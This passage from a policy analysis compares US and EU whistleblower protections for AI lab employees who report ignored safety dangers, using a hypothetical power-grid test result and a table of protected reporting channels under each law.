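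The security provision should appeal to people who want stricter protection for AI secrets, since it helps staff report a lab that guards those secrets badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo warning OpenAI's board about foreign spies would fit the provision if a court accepted that directors work for the company.

Staff could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Bullock and Arnold point out that reports to the media or watchdog groups would not qualify for protection, and that reports of highly speculative future harms probably would not either.

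Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* traces this procedure to Sarbanes-Oxley and other laws. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to a federal court and a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, damages and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the claim into arbitration first.

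The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which could cause difficulty because the existing trade secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the researcher gave an agency a secret document about a danger that broke no law, the lab might argue that handing it over was unlawful. The researcher could reply that the bill calls ignoring such a danger a "violation". Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

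Senator Chuck Grassley's office says that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for labour law in support of the whistleblower bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues, because Congress has to pass that bill. As of early December 2026, this amendment was the whistleblower bill's latest known step, and the bill is not known to have become law. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower provisions. A separate House proposal for the defence bill would set up AI incident reporting inside the Defense Department and protect some disclosures, though *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls other details vague.

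### Whether to widen it

Sayidali and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, supported the bill but asked Congress for three additions. They argued that the bill helps people who have already spoken, but that broad confidentiality agreements silence those still deciding, because many employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. They would make it unlawful to impose such agreements, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on impeding whistleblowers already does for agreements that restrict reports to its staff.

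They also want the law to cover people the lab does not pay. Outside researchers often test models under an access agreement, and a lab can close their accounts if it dislikes what they find. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so an unpaid tester would have no claim.

Gitau and colleagues' remaining concern is that the bill promises double back pay without saying whether that includes equity. It might not, since a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If equity is excluded, double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, or 86% to 112% of what the engineer would have earned, so the doubling would do little more than make up for the lost equity.

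Gitau and colleagues would go further. They want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, protection for staff whose visas depend on their employer, and coverage of state AI laws. They would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", because a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, to claim that the employee had no protection. In the power grid case, managers might say they had held a meeting about the result.

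Their boldest proposal would protect public disclosure on conditions much like Europe's. A person could go public if official channels had failed, if there was an imminent and serious danger, or if reporting through those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. They see this as a lighter alternative to regulation, because companies could develop products freely while staff could still warn the public.

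Security advocates have good reason to object to that proposal as written, because it has no exclusion for model weights, training methods or working attacks. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, warn that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. An amendment could address the objection by protecting only the disclosure of information the public needs in order to understand the danger.

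Employers can also object that wider rights encourage lawsuits, as critics did when California added legal fees to section 1102.5. This objection is stronger against another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals, a federal version of the 90-day presumption, because an employee who expected to be dismissed could file a report to make dismissal harder. The company could still rebut the presumption with records of poor work from before the report.

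So far there is little sign of organised opposition to whistleblower protection itself. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry resistance to the federal bill. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter, but those positions were on the whole bill. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", though this does not commit the company to wider rights for its own staff.

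### Government contractors and intelligence staff

Some lab staff may already have a federal right to report dangers that break no law. Section 4712 of title 41 protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general and company managers responsible for investigating misconduct. Gitau and colleagues cite the section as a model for covering outside evaluators, but it may also cover staff at labs that hold federal contracts. A similar law applies to Defense Department contracts.

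If the power grid researcher worked at a lab with a Defense Department agreement, existing law might therefore protect them if they told Congress about the danger. This is an inference, and a court could require a link between the danger and the government's contract, or decide that the lab's agreement was not the kind of contract the law covers.

Congress is considering extending the contractor law. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the House debated S. 4631, which would protect contractors even when a federal employee orders the reprisal. Members approved it by voice, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who was managing the bill, objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote. Grothman supported the bill, so he probably objected to get a recorded vote. The bill could help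 someone whom a lab dismissed under pressure from a federal official.

Intelligence staff can report concerns through official channels, but whistleblower law doesn't protect them if they give secrets to the press. A 1998 law lets them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through the inspector general, to the congressional intelligence committees. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 statute forbid retaliation for using approved channels, but mostly leave enforcement to the executive branch.

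Most other federal employees have more freedom with unclassified information. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some flights. The Transportation Security Administration dismissed him, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court held that whistleblower law could protect him, because no statute had specifically forbidden the disclosure, only an agency regulation. Gitau and colleagues overlook this case when they call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. The case does not help lab staff, though, because the law MacLean relied on covers federal employees.

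If the federal AI bill passed, lab staff would be more like intelligence staff, in that the law would protect them when they spoke to officials but not to reporters. They would have better access to the courts than intelligence staff and, in most cases, much less reason to fear prison.

### One ignored test result under each law

The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher from retaliation for reporting the power grid result. Its entries are for a researcher who meets the conditions in the second column and reveals nothing classified.

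| Law | Who is covered, and for reporting what | Manager | State attorney general | Congress | Outside evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk staff; a catastrophic risk as defined, or a breach of SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Any employee in California; suspected illegality | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Workers in New York; suspected illegality or a danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
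| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies; suspected fraud | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Federal contractor laws | Staff of federal contractors; a danger or contract-related illegality | If responsible for investigating | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive | Workers in the EU; a suspected breach of the AI Act | Yes | No; EU and national authorities instead | No | No | On conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Staff and contractors; an ignored danger, federal illegality or weak security | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
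| The same bill with the public disclosure and state law amendments | As above, plus breaches of state AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes | On conditions | On conditions |

Telling a manager is legally the safest choice, but in this example the managers ignored the result. A state attorney general is a good choice for an employee in California who can identify a broken promise or a false statement. Congress is a better choice for someone who can show a danger but no violation, if they work in New York or the contractor laws cover them.

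American law treats an outside evaluator much like a reporter, which is hard to justify because an evaluator can check the result in private. An employee whose job includes briefing the evaluator needs no special protection until the lab decides that a briefing went too far. Tomek Korbak says this happened to him at OpenAI. SB 53 would probably not have protected his conversations with METR, even if he was a covered employee, because METR is not on its list of recipients.

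Reporting to an official first does not protect a researcher who later gives a newspaper interview. Suppose a researcher reports a safety concern to California's attorney general, hears nothing for months and then speaks to a reporter. The lab could not lawfully dismiss the researcher for the report, but it could say that it acted because the interview broke a confidentiality agreement. Courts may accept that breach as an independent reason for the dismissal.

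### What a first case would settle

A retaliation suit under SB 53 would probably begin with a request for an injunction, so a judge might have to interpret the law within weeks. The judge would need to decide whether the employee was responsible for managing risk, which would clarify whether the law protects engineers, security staff and policy researchers. If the employee had reported to a senator, the judge would also have to decide whether Congress is a federal authority. A final judgment could show whether an employee can recover damages and lost equity or only legal fees.

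An enforcement action by California's attorney general could settle whether a lab breaks the law by going ahead after a bad test result when it had promised caution in its framework. If a court ruled that it does, many safety disputes would become reportable violations, and section 1102.5 would also protect employees outside the risk team who reported them. If the court instead gave labs wide discretion to interpret their own frameworks, California staff would have little protection for reporting any danger short of the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers.
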